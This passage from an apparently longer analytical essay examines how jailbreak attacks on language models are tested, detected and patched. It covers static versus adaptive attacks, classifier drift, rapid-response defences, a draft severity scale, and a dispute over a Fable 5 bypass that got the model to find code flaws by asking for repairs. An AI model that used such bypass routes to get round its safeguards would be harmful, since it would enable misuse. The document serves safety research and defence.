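| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Jailbreaks from OpenAI's earlier testing periods | Yes, if earlier testers kept it private |
| Anthropic, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming | People trying to get past its safeguards | Yes |

The table lists individual tests that the companies chose to describe, and each company also tests in other ways, so it can't show that OpenAI moved from public attacks to private ones between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. It does show that the largest developers don't limit their testing to published attacks, such as those in AdvBench papers. One lab used 700,000 hours of processor time to look for new jailbreaks.

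Smaller companies probably depend more on public material. A business that adds a chatbot to its website can run garak or PyRIT for free, but is unlikely to have a team of specialists or a bounty programme. The same is true of many people who use open-weight models. When researchers publish an attack and someone adds it to a scanner, these users may benefit more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which may already have seen something similar.

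Private tests can also depend on published work indirectly. A red-teamer who has read about an attack may try a variation on it, and the company may then store that variation as a private finding. OpenAI's collection from earlier testing periods could contain many such prompts. To measure this influence, developers would have to record where each idea came from, as well as whether the exact prompt was public. They could then report, without releasing any prompts, what share of their successful attacks used a type of attack already described in a paper.

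Automated search may also depend on published attacks. In the 2026 study *Claudini*, an AI agent that started with a library of earlier attack methods developed new ones that outperformed them. A developer can therefore test unpublished attacks even if the search starts from published methods. A published method can also keep influencing tests after developers have patched the original attack, because later searches can build on it.

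This makes it hard to judge the value of one more jailbreak paper. A minor variation may add almost nothing to a library that already contains dozens of similar methods, while a new kind of attack could give the search a new starting point. Researchers could test this by repeating the search with a different group of papers removed from the library each time. If removing most of the minor papers did not change which attacks the search found, that would support Rando's view that the field could do without those papers.

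## Whether resisting known attacks predicts resisting new ones

A model can do well on a set of published attacks because its developer has reduced the weakness they exploit, or because its safeguards have learned to recognise those particular attacks. A static test can give the same score in both cases, but in the second the model is still open to new attacks on the same weakness.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to resist four well-known attack families, and some attackers also use a fifth that nobody has published. The numbers in this example are invented.

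| | Four known families | Unpublished family |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before training | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate after training | 2% | 45% |

The static test contains only the known families, so its attack success rate falls from 50% to 2%. If 30% of real attacks come from the unpublished family, the real success rate is

$$0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 45\% = 14.9\%$$

The training greatly reduced the real rate from 50%, but the rate is still seven times the test result. Attackers also tend to drop methods that stop working. If the unpublished family grows to 70% of attacks, the real rate rises to 32.1% while the test result stays at 2%.

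This result depends mostly on the unpublished family's 45% success rate after training. If training had also cut that rate to 5%, the real rate would have started at 2.9%, and the static test would have been a good guide to it.

Maple and colleagues expect that developers may increasingly set their models to refuse prompts with the features of known jailbreaks. They think this could make models more resistant with little effect on legitimate users. This approach should work well against people who copy prompts from the internet, but less well against anyone who can write a prompt without those features.

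### How quickly a detector goes out of date

The best evidence on how detectors perform over time comes from Piet and colleagues. Their JailbreaksOverTime dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. They trained a safety classifier on the first month and left it unchanged for the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, at a setting that flagged about one benign query in a thousand.

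Piet and colleagues then retrained the classifier every week, using its own labels for the new prompts as training data. Over the whole period, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, matching the result from correct human labels. A developer could therefore keep up with gradual changes without labelling new prompts by hand, provided the classifier started out accurate. When the classifier started with only one week of human-labelled data, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks even with a looser limit on false alarms.

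These results probably understate how hard it is to keep up with new jailbreaks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are samples from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, the early prompt-sharing site. Piet and colleagues favoured exploits that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and attached a different harmful request to each sample. Each exploit appears about 39 times on average, so the retrained classifier was often tested on wording from its training data. This reasonably imitates many people copying a popular prompt, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that are really new.

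The dataset also leaves out multi-turn attacks, computer-optimised attacks, and jailbreaks written for a single purpose. Leaving out multi-turn attacks matters because people can be very good at them. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared human attackers, who could spread a request over several turns, with six automated attacks. The humans had markedly higher success rates against the four defences tested.

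Piet and colleagues separately tested their retrained classifier on two families of machine-generated attacks that weren't in the dataset. It caught only 10% of the successful attacks from one family and 14% from the other, compared with 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the dataset. Weekly retraining had kept the classifier up to date with the kind of attack in the dataset but hadn't prepared it for these very different ones.

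Piet and colleagues had more success with a system that checks what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the same two families. But it raised false alarms on about 1% of benign queries, and it starts only after the model has produced a harmful answer. They suggest using it to alert human analysts to new kinds of attack.

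All these jailbreaks are three years old, and there seems to be no newer public dataset that follows real attacks in the same way. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) still cites JailbreaksOverTime as its evidence that detectors get worse over time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used real jailbreaks, but its researchers inserted them into a stream of prompts at a point they chose. Their monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, many of which reused the same few examples. This is useful evidence that a developer can detect a sudden change, but it can't show how fast attacks change on their own.

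### Attacks left out of training

Researchers can also simulate a new attack by leaving a known type out of a classifier's training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) did this with several types, one at a time. Detection fell most for prompts that appeal to the model's ethics, which were the least similar to the other types. A classifier may therefore detect a new attack quite well if it resembles known ones, but badly if it doesn't.

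In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested downloadable safety classifiers on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Nine classifiers were 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts. The classifier that was most accurate on the public prompts had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Young suspects that some of the classifiers were trained on the public prompts, but the comparison is too uneven to show this. The public prompts included hundreds of harmless ones, which most of the classifiers rarely blocked, while 135 of the 145 new prompts called for a refusal. Many of the new prompts also hid the harm in a business or research setting. The classifiers got an average of 57% of older jailbreaks collected from real users wrong, and they should have done better on those if they had simply memorised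 public attacks.

The smallest drop, 6.5 points, didn't indicate a good classifier either, because that classifier had been right on only 56.2% of the public prompts.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a defence that adjusts selected parts of a model's internal workings. When the researchers trained it only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks. Adding handwritten and machine-generated jailbreaks to the training data raised this only to 96.58%. The over-refusal rate was about 10% in both cases.

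Here resistance carried over almost completely to new attacks, and adding a collection of known jailbreaks to the training data made almost no difference. The defence may have learned to recognise harmful requests in general. If other defences can do the same, developers may need published jailbreaks more for testing than for training.

A test with only one attack family can make the wrong safeguard look best. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against two automated attacks. One was a genetic search, which keeps altering and recombining prompts, and the other used a language model to write prompts.

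| Safeguard | Success rate of genetic search | Success rate of model-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model | 3% | About 19% |
| Added instruction encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard model looks better than the added instruction against the genetic search, but worse against attacks written by a language model. The genetic search typically tried 720 prompts per request, while the language model tried only 24. This difference probably explains much of the genetic search's success against the added instruction. It also makes the guard model's result more worrying, because the model-written attacks beat it more often than the genetic search did, with far fewer tries.

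### When the attacker can adjust

An adaptive test imitates a real attacker, who can see what a chatbot refuses and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on twelve published defences and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them. The original reports gave rates near zero for most of the twelve.

Nasr and colleagues also observe that researchers now commonly test defences by reusing fixed sets of old attacks. Those attacks worked on some earlier model when they came out, but nobody designed them to beat the defence being tested. The practice persists partly because automated adaptive attacks need a lot of computing power and skilled human attackers are expensive to hire.

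Prompt injection, a related attack, shows a similar but smaller gap. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for an innocent user, such as an email or a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

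The real gap may be smaller. The static tests covered 420 cases, but He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they call a vulnerable subset, because running every attack on all 420 was impractical. If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, the choice of cases explains some of the gap.

In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) added existing defences to an open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tested it on harmful requests from HarmBench. They used static jailbreaks, which were written in advance, and two adaptive attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revised their prompts after seeing the model's answers.

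| Attack | No added defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks written in advance | 25.6% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% |

Both defences removed more than 60% of the successful attacks in the static test but made almost no difference against AutoDAN-Turbo. A company that relied on the static test would have thought it had dealt with most of the problem.

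Defences don't always do well on static tests. On WildJailbreak, another fixed collection, Llama Guard 3 cut the attack success rate only from 31.4% to 29.3%. A defence that does well against one set of old attacks can therefore do poorly even against another set of old attacks.

Le and colleagues also tested two stronger open models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Even with no added defence, static attacks succeeded so rarely against these models that there was little room to compare defences. The adaptive attacks still succeeded about 16% to 30% of the time. The static results did correctly predict that both models would resist adaptive attacks better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With only three models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that static tests may be better for ranking models than for measuring how safe each one is.

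*Self-Evolving Defense* proposes a rival to existing defences, so Le and colleagues had a reason to look for attacks that those defences couldn't handle. Their defence turns each successful attack into a general rule and gives the model the relevant rules when later requests arrive. It cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 17.8% and X-Teaming's to 7.8%. Learning from known attacks can therefore give real protection against an attacker who adapts, at least if the defence keeps learning too.

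### Old jailbreaks on new models

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8. Only 11 worked in a shortened test of the next model, Fable 5.

This is good news, and better evidence than a single benchmark score, because the attacks had all worked before. The fall from 130 to 91 is more reliable than the count of 11 for Fable 5, which Hall calls a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model and cut the testing short. 0DIN doesn't appear to have published a fuller count since the model returned. Hall also doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so we can't calculate success rates or check whether 0DIN added attacks between tests.

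0DIN sells this kind of testing, including a scanner with more than 400 attack probes. It benefits from showing that old jailbreaks still work on new models, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the fall.

The fall shouldn't be credited to publication alone. 0DIN's catalogue draws on vulnerabilities that researchers report to its platform, and much of it is probably unpublished. Anthropic may have heard about some of the attacks privately, or it may have made its models harder to jailbreak in general. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch and gave the model the strongest safeguards it had ever used. Those changes could have stopped many old jailbreaks that no one at Anthropic had seen.

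The UK AISI team that Davies described needed far longer to break a newer model than an older one, which is some evidence of progress also against attackers who search for an attack that works. But the improvement in Anthropic's largest models may not extend to its smaller ones. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* put Claude's Haiku and Sonnet families among the five most jailbroken over a six-month period.

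### New combinations of old techniques

FAR.AI combined mostly public techniques, but developers are unlikely to have seen the exact prompts, so these attacks fall somewhere between old and new. Timm and colleagues found many universal jailbreaks among the combinations for two of the four main models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations that an experienced red-teamer put together were universal in at least one area of harm.

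These results suggest that publishing a technique is not enough to get it blocked. SpaceXAI and Google had the same chance as Anthropic and OpenAI to read about most of these techniques. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, every weakness the team found belonged to a known class of attack with existing defences. Timm and colleagues attribute the better results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards.

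Better resistance in one area of harm didn't carry over to the others either. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreaks, although 91 of 0DIN's catalogued jailbreaks worked on the same model. Both results can be right because FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks and tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have put the most effort into safeguards. 0DIN's catalogue includes at least some jailbreaks it rates as low severity. A model can therefore be hard to misuse for weapons and still have many smaller weaknesses.

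FAR.AI's automatic judge probably made the models look somewhat safer than they were. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would have scored about 76%, just above the 75% that FAR.AI required.

Many universal jailbreaks could exist even if a test finds none. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a standard statistical rule puts the share that could work at no more than about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that still allows for about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimates that a random search with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000 to find one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists.

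A skilled attacker doesn't have to search at random. Timm and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, but they note that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of their attack combinations, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak, either already known or found since, got it to help with cyberattacks.

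## What a reported attack changes in a deployed model

A developer that says it has fixed a jailbreak may have blocked only the reported prompt, covered the attack family so that other wordings fail too, or removed the weakness that the whole family exploits.

| What the patch does | What an attacker needs next | How to check the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the reported prompt | A new wording of the same attack | Rerun the prompt |
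| Covers the attack family | A different kind of attack | Try many new wordings |
| Removes the weakness | A different weakness | Let skilled attackers adapt to the patched model |

Rerunning a reported prompt takes minutes, but a prompt that fails doesn't show whether a reworded version would work. If the complaint about the Inception jailbreak is accurate, the patch failed even this simple check, because the original prompts still worked after Anthropic had marked them as resolved.

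One disclosure illustrates the difference between blocking an attack and removing a weakness. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that an odd but harmless-looking kind of request made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and reproduce passages of its training data, including some people's contact details. They told OpenAI about the attack on August 30 and published 90 days later.

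They pointed out that OpenAI could block requests of this kind fairly easily. But the weakness was that the model had memorised parts of its training data, and filtering requests doesn't remove that text. Someone who found another way to reach it could extract it again. To fix this, OpenAI would have had to change what the model memorised in training.

People may disagree about whether a reported jailbreak reveals a weakness to remove. The best-documented example is the June 2026 patch to Claude Fable 5.

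### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Anyone could use Fable 5, so its safeguards had to keep the public from using the model's most dangerous hacking abilities. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

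Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, tested those safeguards. Katie Moussouris, whose company advises on handling security flaws, read their report and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but when they asked it to fix the code, it produced repairs, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

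Drawing partly on other outlets' reports, Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns about the model with senior officials on Thursday, June 11. Officials had several calls afterward with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that contacted Fable 5 about once a minute, and the script lost access at 9:59 that evening.

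Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Paubox reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

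The 99% figure applies to the specific technique Amazon reported. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour in the report, which suggests that it also stops some other wordings, but Anthropic gave no success rate for those. Fable 5 can still find flaws in code after the patch, and Anthropic wants it to do so for people defending their own software.

The patch may also have changed less for attackers than the 99% suggests. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 found the same flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of an exploit. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 responds instead, so the attacker could get much the same information unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request.

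### What the patch cost ordinary users

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It hasn't said how much more often, which makes it hard to judge whether the patch was worth it.

Even a small increase in wrongly flagged requests can affect many people, because harmless requests are much more common than attacks. Suppose people send Fable 5 a million coding requests, 100 of which use Amazon's technique. The new classifier blocks 99 of those. If it also flags an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, it sends about 5,000 of them to a weaker model, or roughly 50 for every attack it stops. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic could publish the real ones without helping attackers.

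It is hard to block the request Amazon's researchers made without also blocking normal work, because the two look so similar. Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should allow. Fixing simple or already identified flaws counts as harmless. Finding flaws that other models could also find counts as low-risk, but the classifiers still block much of it as a safety margin. Repairing code often involves both finding and fixing flaws, and a programmer who asks for a repair may not know whether the code contains a security flaw.

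Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence. After Fable 5 returned, she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it had. Coding and debugging are the daily work of people who defend software, and most of their organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also thinks other American developers now feel pressure to make their safeguards overly sensitive to avoid similar export controls.

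Her prediction that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" was only partly right. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but the fix caused the false alarms she expected. Without the missing figure, we can't tell how common they were. They may also have become less common since July, as Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce them.

Customers also give up some privacy so that jailbreaks can be patched. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks and respond to them. It says this policy has real drawbacks for its relationships with customers.

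### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, it said the flaws were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It later reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, almost no developer could release a new one.

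The administration judged the jailbreak's severity by what the model could do without its safeguards. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware covered in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said it was hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. He also said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

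A person close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had been given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. White House officials, however, told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Both accounts could be true if the earlier calls were about the jailbreak but didn't mention a specific threat.

There may have been such a threat, but the reports of it are unclear. Nolan and Tom's Hardware both summarise a report by the news outlet Semafor about a suspected Chinese-linked group. Nolan writes that officials suspected the group of using the jailbreak that Amazon found, while Tom's Hardware writes that they suspected it of gaining access to Mythos. A new classifier on Fable 5 would help with the jailbreak but do nothing about a group that already had Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access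 to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak, and nobody has published evidence for either version.

Moussouris doubted that the report described a jailbreak. She argued that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion, but in an Atlantic article that Willison quotes, she says the company wasn't paying her.

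Many other security professionals opposed the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 signatories said that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious this jailbreak was. Some critics suspected a political motive. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether objective security concerns or "something else" had driven the decision.

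Anthropic has the best evidence in this dispute because it compared what an attacker could get from Fable 5 with what the same attacker could get elsewhere. But the comparison used the flaws in Amazon's report, which were fairly easy to find, so it doesn't show whether the same technique would have gotten Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. A better test would use the technique on code with flaws that are much harder to find and count how many Fable 5 found that weaker models missed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account doesn't describe a test like this.

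### Amazon's private report and Pliny's public claim

Some accounts attribute the government's order to a different jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's release, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted on X about getting past its restrictions, with screenshots of answers on subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives. On June 16, Hall, writing for Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN, called this viral post the immediate cause of the suspension.

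That is almost certainly wrong. Three days earlier, the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) had cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that prompted the controls. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found it, which fits Amazon but not a pseudonymous hacker. Anthropic later named Amazon too. Officials may have seen Pliny's post, but neither Sacks nor Anthropic mentions it as a reason for the order.

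The two jailbreaks also led to different responses. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny hadn't got past the separate classifiers and had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a limitation of nearly all language models. It said some of the answers in the screenshots hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. A review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

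Whether a developer patches an attack doesn't depend only on how serious it thinks the attack is. Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim but patched Amazon's finding, although it considered both minor. The main difference was probably that the government wouldn't let Fable 5 return until Anthropic had dealt with Amazon's finding.

The pressure behind the order came from a private report rather than Pliny's post, so the case doesn't support the view that publicity makes developers act. It wasn't typical coordinated disclosure either, because Amazon's chief executive took the matter to officials and, as Kahn notes, it is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic. Moussouris publicly described the technique, to argue that it was harmless, about two weeks before Anthropic announced the new classifier. Nobody could use it on Fable 5 in the meantime because the model was offline.

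### The draft severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began developing a common way to grade jailbreaks. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for a finding of no real concern to CJS-4 for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

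- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
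- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique, from 0 for one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential to the full score for one that is public or very easy to find.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, if the jailbreak has no near-term fix, or if combining it with other known problems makes it worse. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

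The example below follows one jailbreak as circumstances change. The scores are invented, and for simplicity every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted researcher reports it and keeps it confidential | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Someone posts the technique online | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Free tools begin to offer much of the same help | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
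| Free tools offer all of the same help | 0 | n/a | n/a | n/a | CJS-0 |

Posting the technique adds four points to the jailbreak's score, although the jailbreak can do no more than before. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, so this one would get higher priority. If the harmful output becomes available elsewhere, the jailbreak's priority falls, because attackers no longer need it to get that output. Publishing one harmful answer would lower the capability gain only for that answer, and a broad jailbreak could still produce many others.

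Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been very dangerous. Every security scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that helped a model find it today would be CJS-0.

The discoverability rule makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since more people can use a public attack. But it also gives an impatient finder a reason to publish, which a private reporting channel should discourage. Anthropic could reduce this problem by using its power to raise the score of a confidential jailbreak that has gone unpatched for a long time.

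The capability rule rates a jailbreak's severity by comparing the jailbroken model with whatever else is widely available, including other companies' models. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model are rated less severe, even though the total danger has grown. Each developer could then reasonably decide that jailbreaks of its own model don't matter much.

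The scale wouldn't have settled the argument about Fable 5 either. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. On that view, its capability gain was zero and the scoring would stop there. Someone who believed the technique gave access to Mythos's special abilities would score it much higher. The scale does at least make clear that they disagree about whether attackers gained abilities other models lack, which they could test.

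### Learning from a few examples

Each report would be much more useful to developers if one example were enough to block a whole family of attacks. In a 2024 study of rapid response, Peng and colleagues tested this with defences that learned from one example of each attack strategy and many imitations written by a language model.

The best of the five defences, a retrained input classifier, cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. Peng and colleagues also altered the attacks, for instance by encoding the words differently or moving the request to a new setting, to imitate attackers who adjust after a patch. The classifier still cut the success rate of these versions by 93.6%.

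Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both groups. With the full set of imitations, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped somewhat, but increasing their number helped more.

All five defences refused more harmless requests than before. The increase was very small for the retrained classifier, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted it to keep its original refusal rate. They also suspect it had adapted to the collection of ordinary chats they used for both training and testing. A company whose users ask different kinds of questions might see more false alarms.

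These results show that a patch can cover an attack family, but not that it removes the weakness, because every altered attack still belonged to one of the six strategies in the training data. Peng and colleagues also assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact. In practice, someone has to notice or report the jailbreak before retraining can begin.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rapid Poison* that companies use the method in production, including in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections for its more capable models.

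*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also finds that defences can learn quickly from attacks they initially miss. It reports that existing safety classifiers could stop as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind missing from their training data. The paper's own classifier flags prompts that seem unlike anything in its training data and learns from them. It flagged 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and needed a median of two updates to block all the attacks in a test. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta, needed about twice as many updates.

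Updating a classifier to catch new attacks can make it worse at its ordinary work. After the updates, *AdaptiveGuard* scored 85% on familiar material and Llama Guard scored 80%, on a measure that counts both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The tests used ten published attack methods, so they are weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has described. Le and colleagues' defence, which turns each successful attack into a general rule, is more encouraging on this point because it was tested against attackers who kept adjusting.

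Google is more doubtful about what a report can achieve. It leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty programme because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* also quotes the company as saying in October 2025 that a bounty programme isn't the right format for problems with a model's content.

Google's concern is partly about how to grade jailbreaks. Its earlier post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, said the company planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems, to help it develop objective ways to assess them. This objection is more practical than the claim that jailbreaks take a long time to fix, because a bounty programme has to decide whether a report is new and how much it is worth, and it can't easily do that if nobody agrees on what counts as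 the same jailbreak.

Both positions are right about different kinds of patch. Google has good reason to think that removing a weakness takes years, and no study of rapid response shows otherwise. But the experiments show that a developer can often block an attack family within a few updates, which is a good reason to collect reports now. Blocking one family after another also gives researchers more time to look for a way to remove the underlying weakness.

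### Patching speed as part of the defence

Developers who can't prevent every jailbreak can still try to make each one useless before it does much harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* includes this idea in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit. Its hypothetical developer looks for new jailbreaks on the internet, through a bounty and on black markets, and updates its safeguards daily.

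The argument starts with an estimate of the harm that people could do in a year:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of people who try to cause a particular large-scale harm, and $D$ is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards reduce the risk by making each useful answer take longer to get, so fewer people succeed before they give up. The developer estimates that delay by paying skilled testers to get past the safeguards.

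A universal jailbreak removes the delay until the developer patches it. In an example simulation where safeguards suddenly stop working altogether, the risk takes about three months to cross the limit, because someone planning this kind of harm has months of other work to do. The developer promises to correct any such problem within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. All of these numbers depend on illustrative estimates, and the one-month deadline is arbitrary.

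How much a faster patch helps depends on how many answers an attacker can use in a day. The safety case assumes that a novice benefits from no more than three. At that rate, a jailbreak that lasts one day gives the attacker three useful answers, and one that lasts 19 days gives 57. An attacker who needs 100 answers would have to find about 34 jailbreaks if each were patched in a day, but only two if each patch took 19 days.

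When a patching system is being tested, a tester who finds a universal jailbreak could get answers to every test question before the next daily update. Under the safety case, the developer therefore updates the safeguards during tests after every three successful answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several altered copies of one and give each to a different tester. This shows how well the patch covers the attack family and gives a more reliable result than waiting for more discoveries.

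The argument doesn't work for harms that need only one or two answers, a problem that *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* leaves open. Peng and colleagues give the same warning about rapid response. Some cyberattacks may need only one answer, such as one that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software. Fast patching therefore probably protects people better against a months-long weapons project than against some of the hacking that worried officials about Fable 5.

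### How long fixes take

Public records rarely give both the date of a report and the date of a fix. Of the four cases below, only the record for Fable 5 comes close to giving both.

| Case | Report | Next known event | Days between them | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction from ChatGPT | August 30, 2023 | Researchers publish on November 28, 2023 | 90 | Date unclear |
| Inception, several chatbots | March 2025 | CERT/CC publishes on April 25, 2025 | 50 for most of the companies | Dates unclear |
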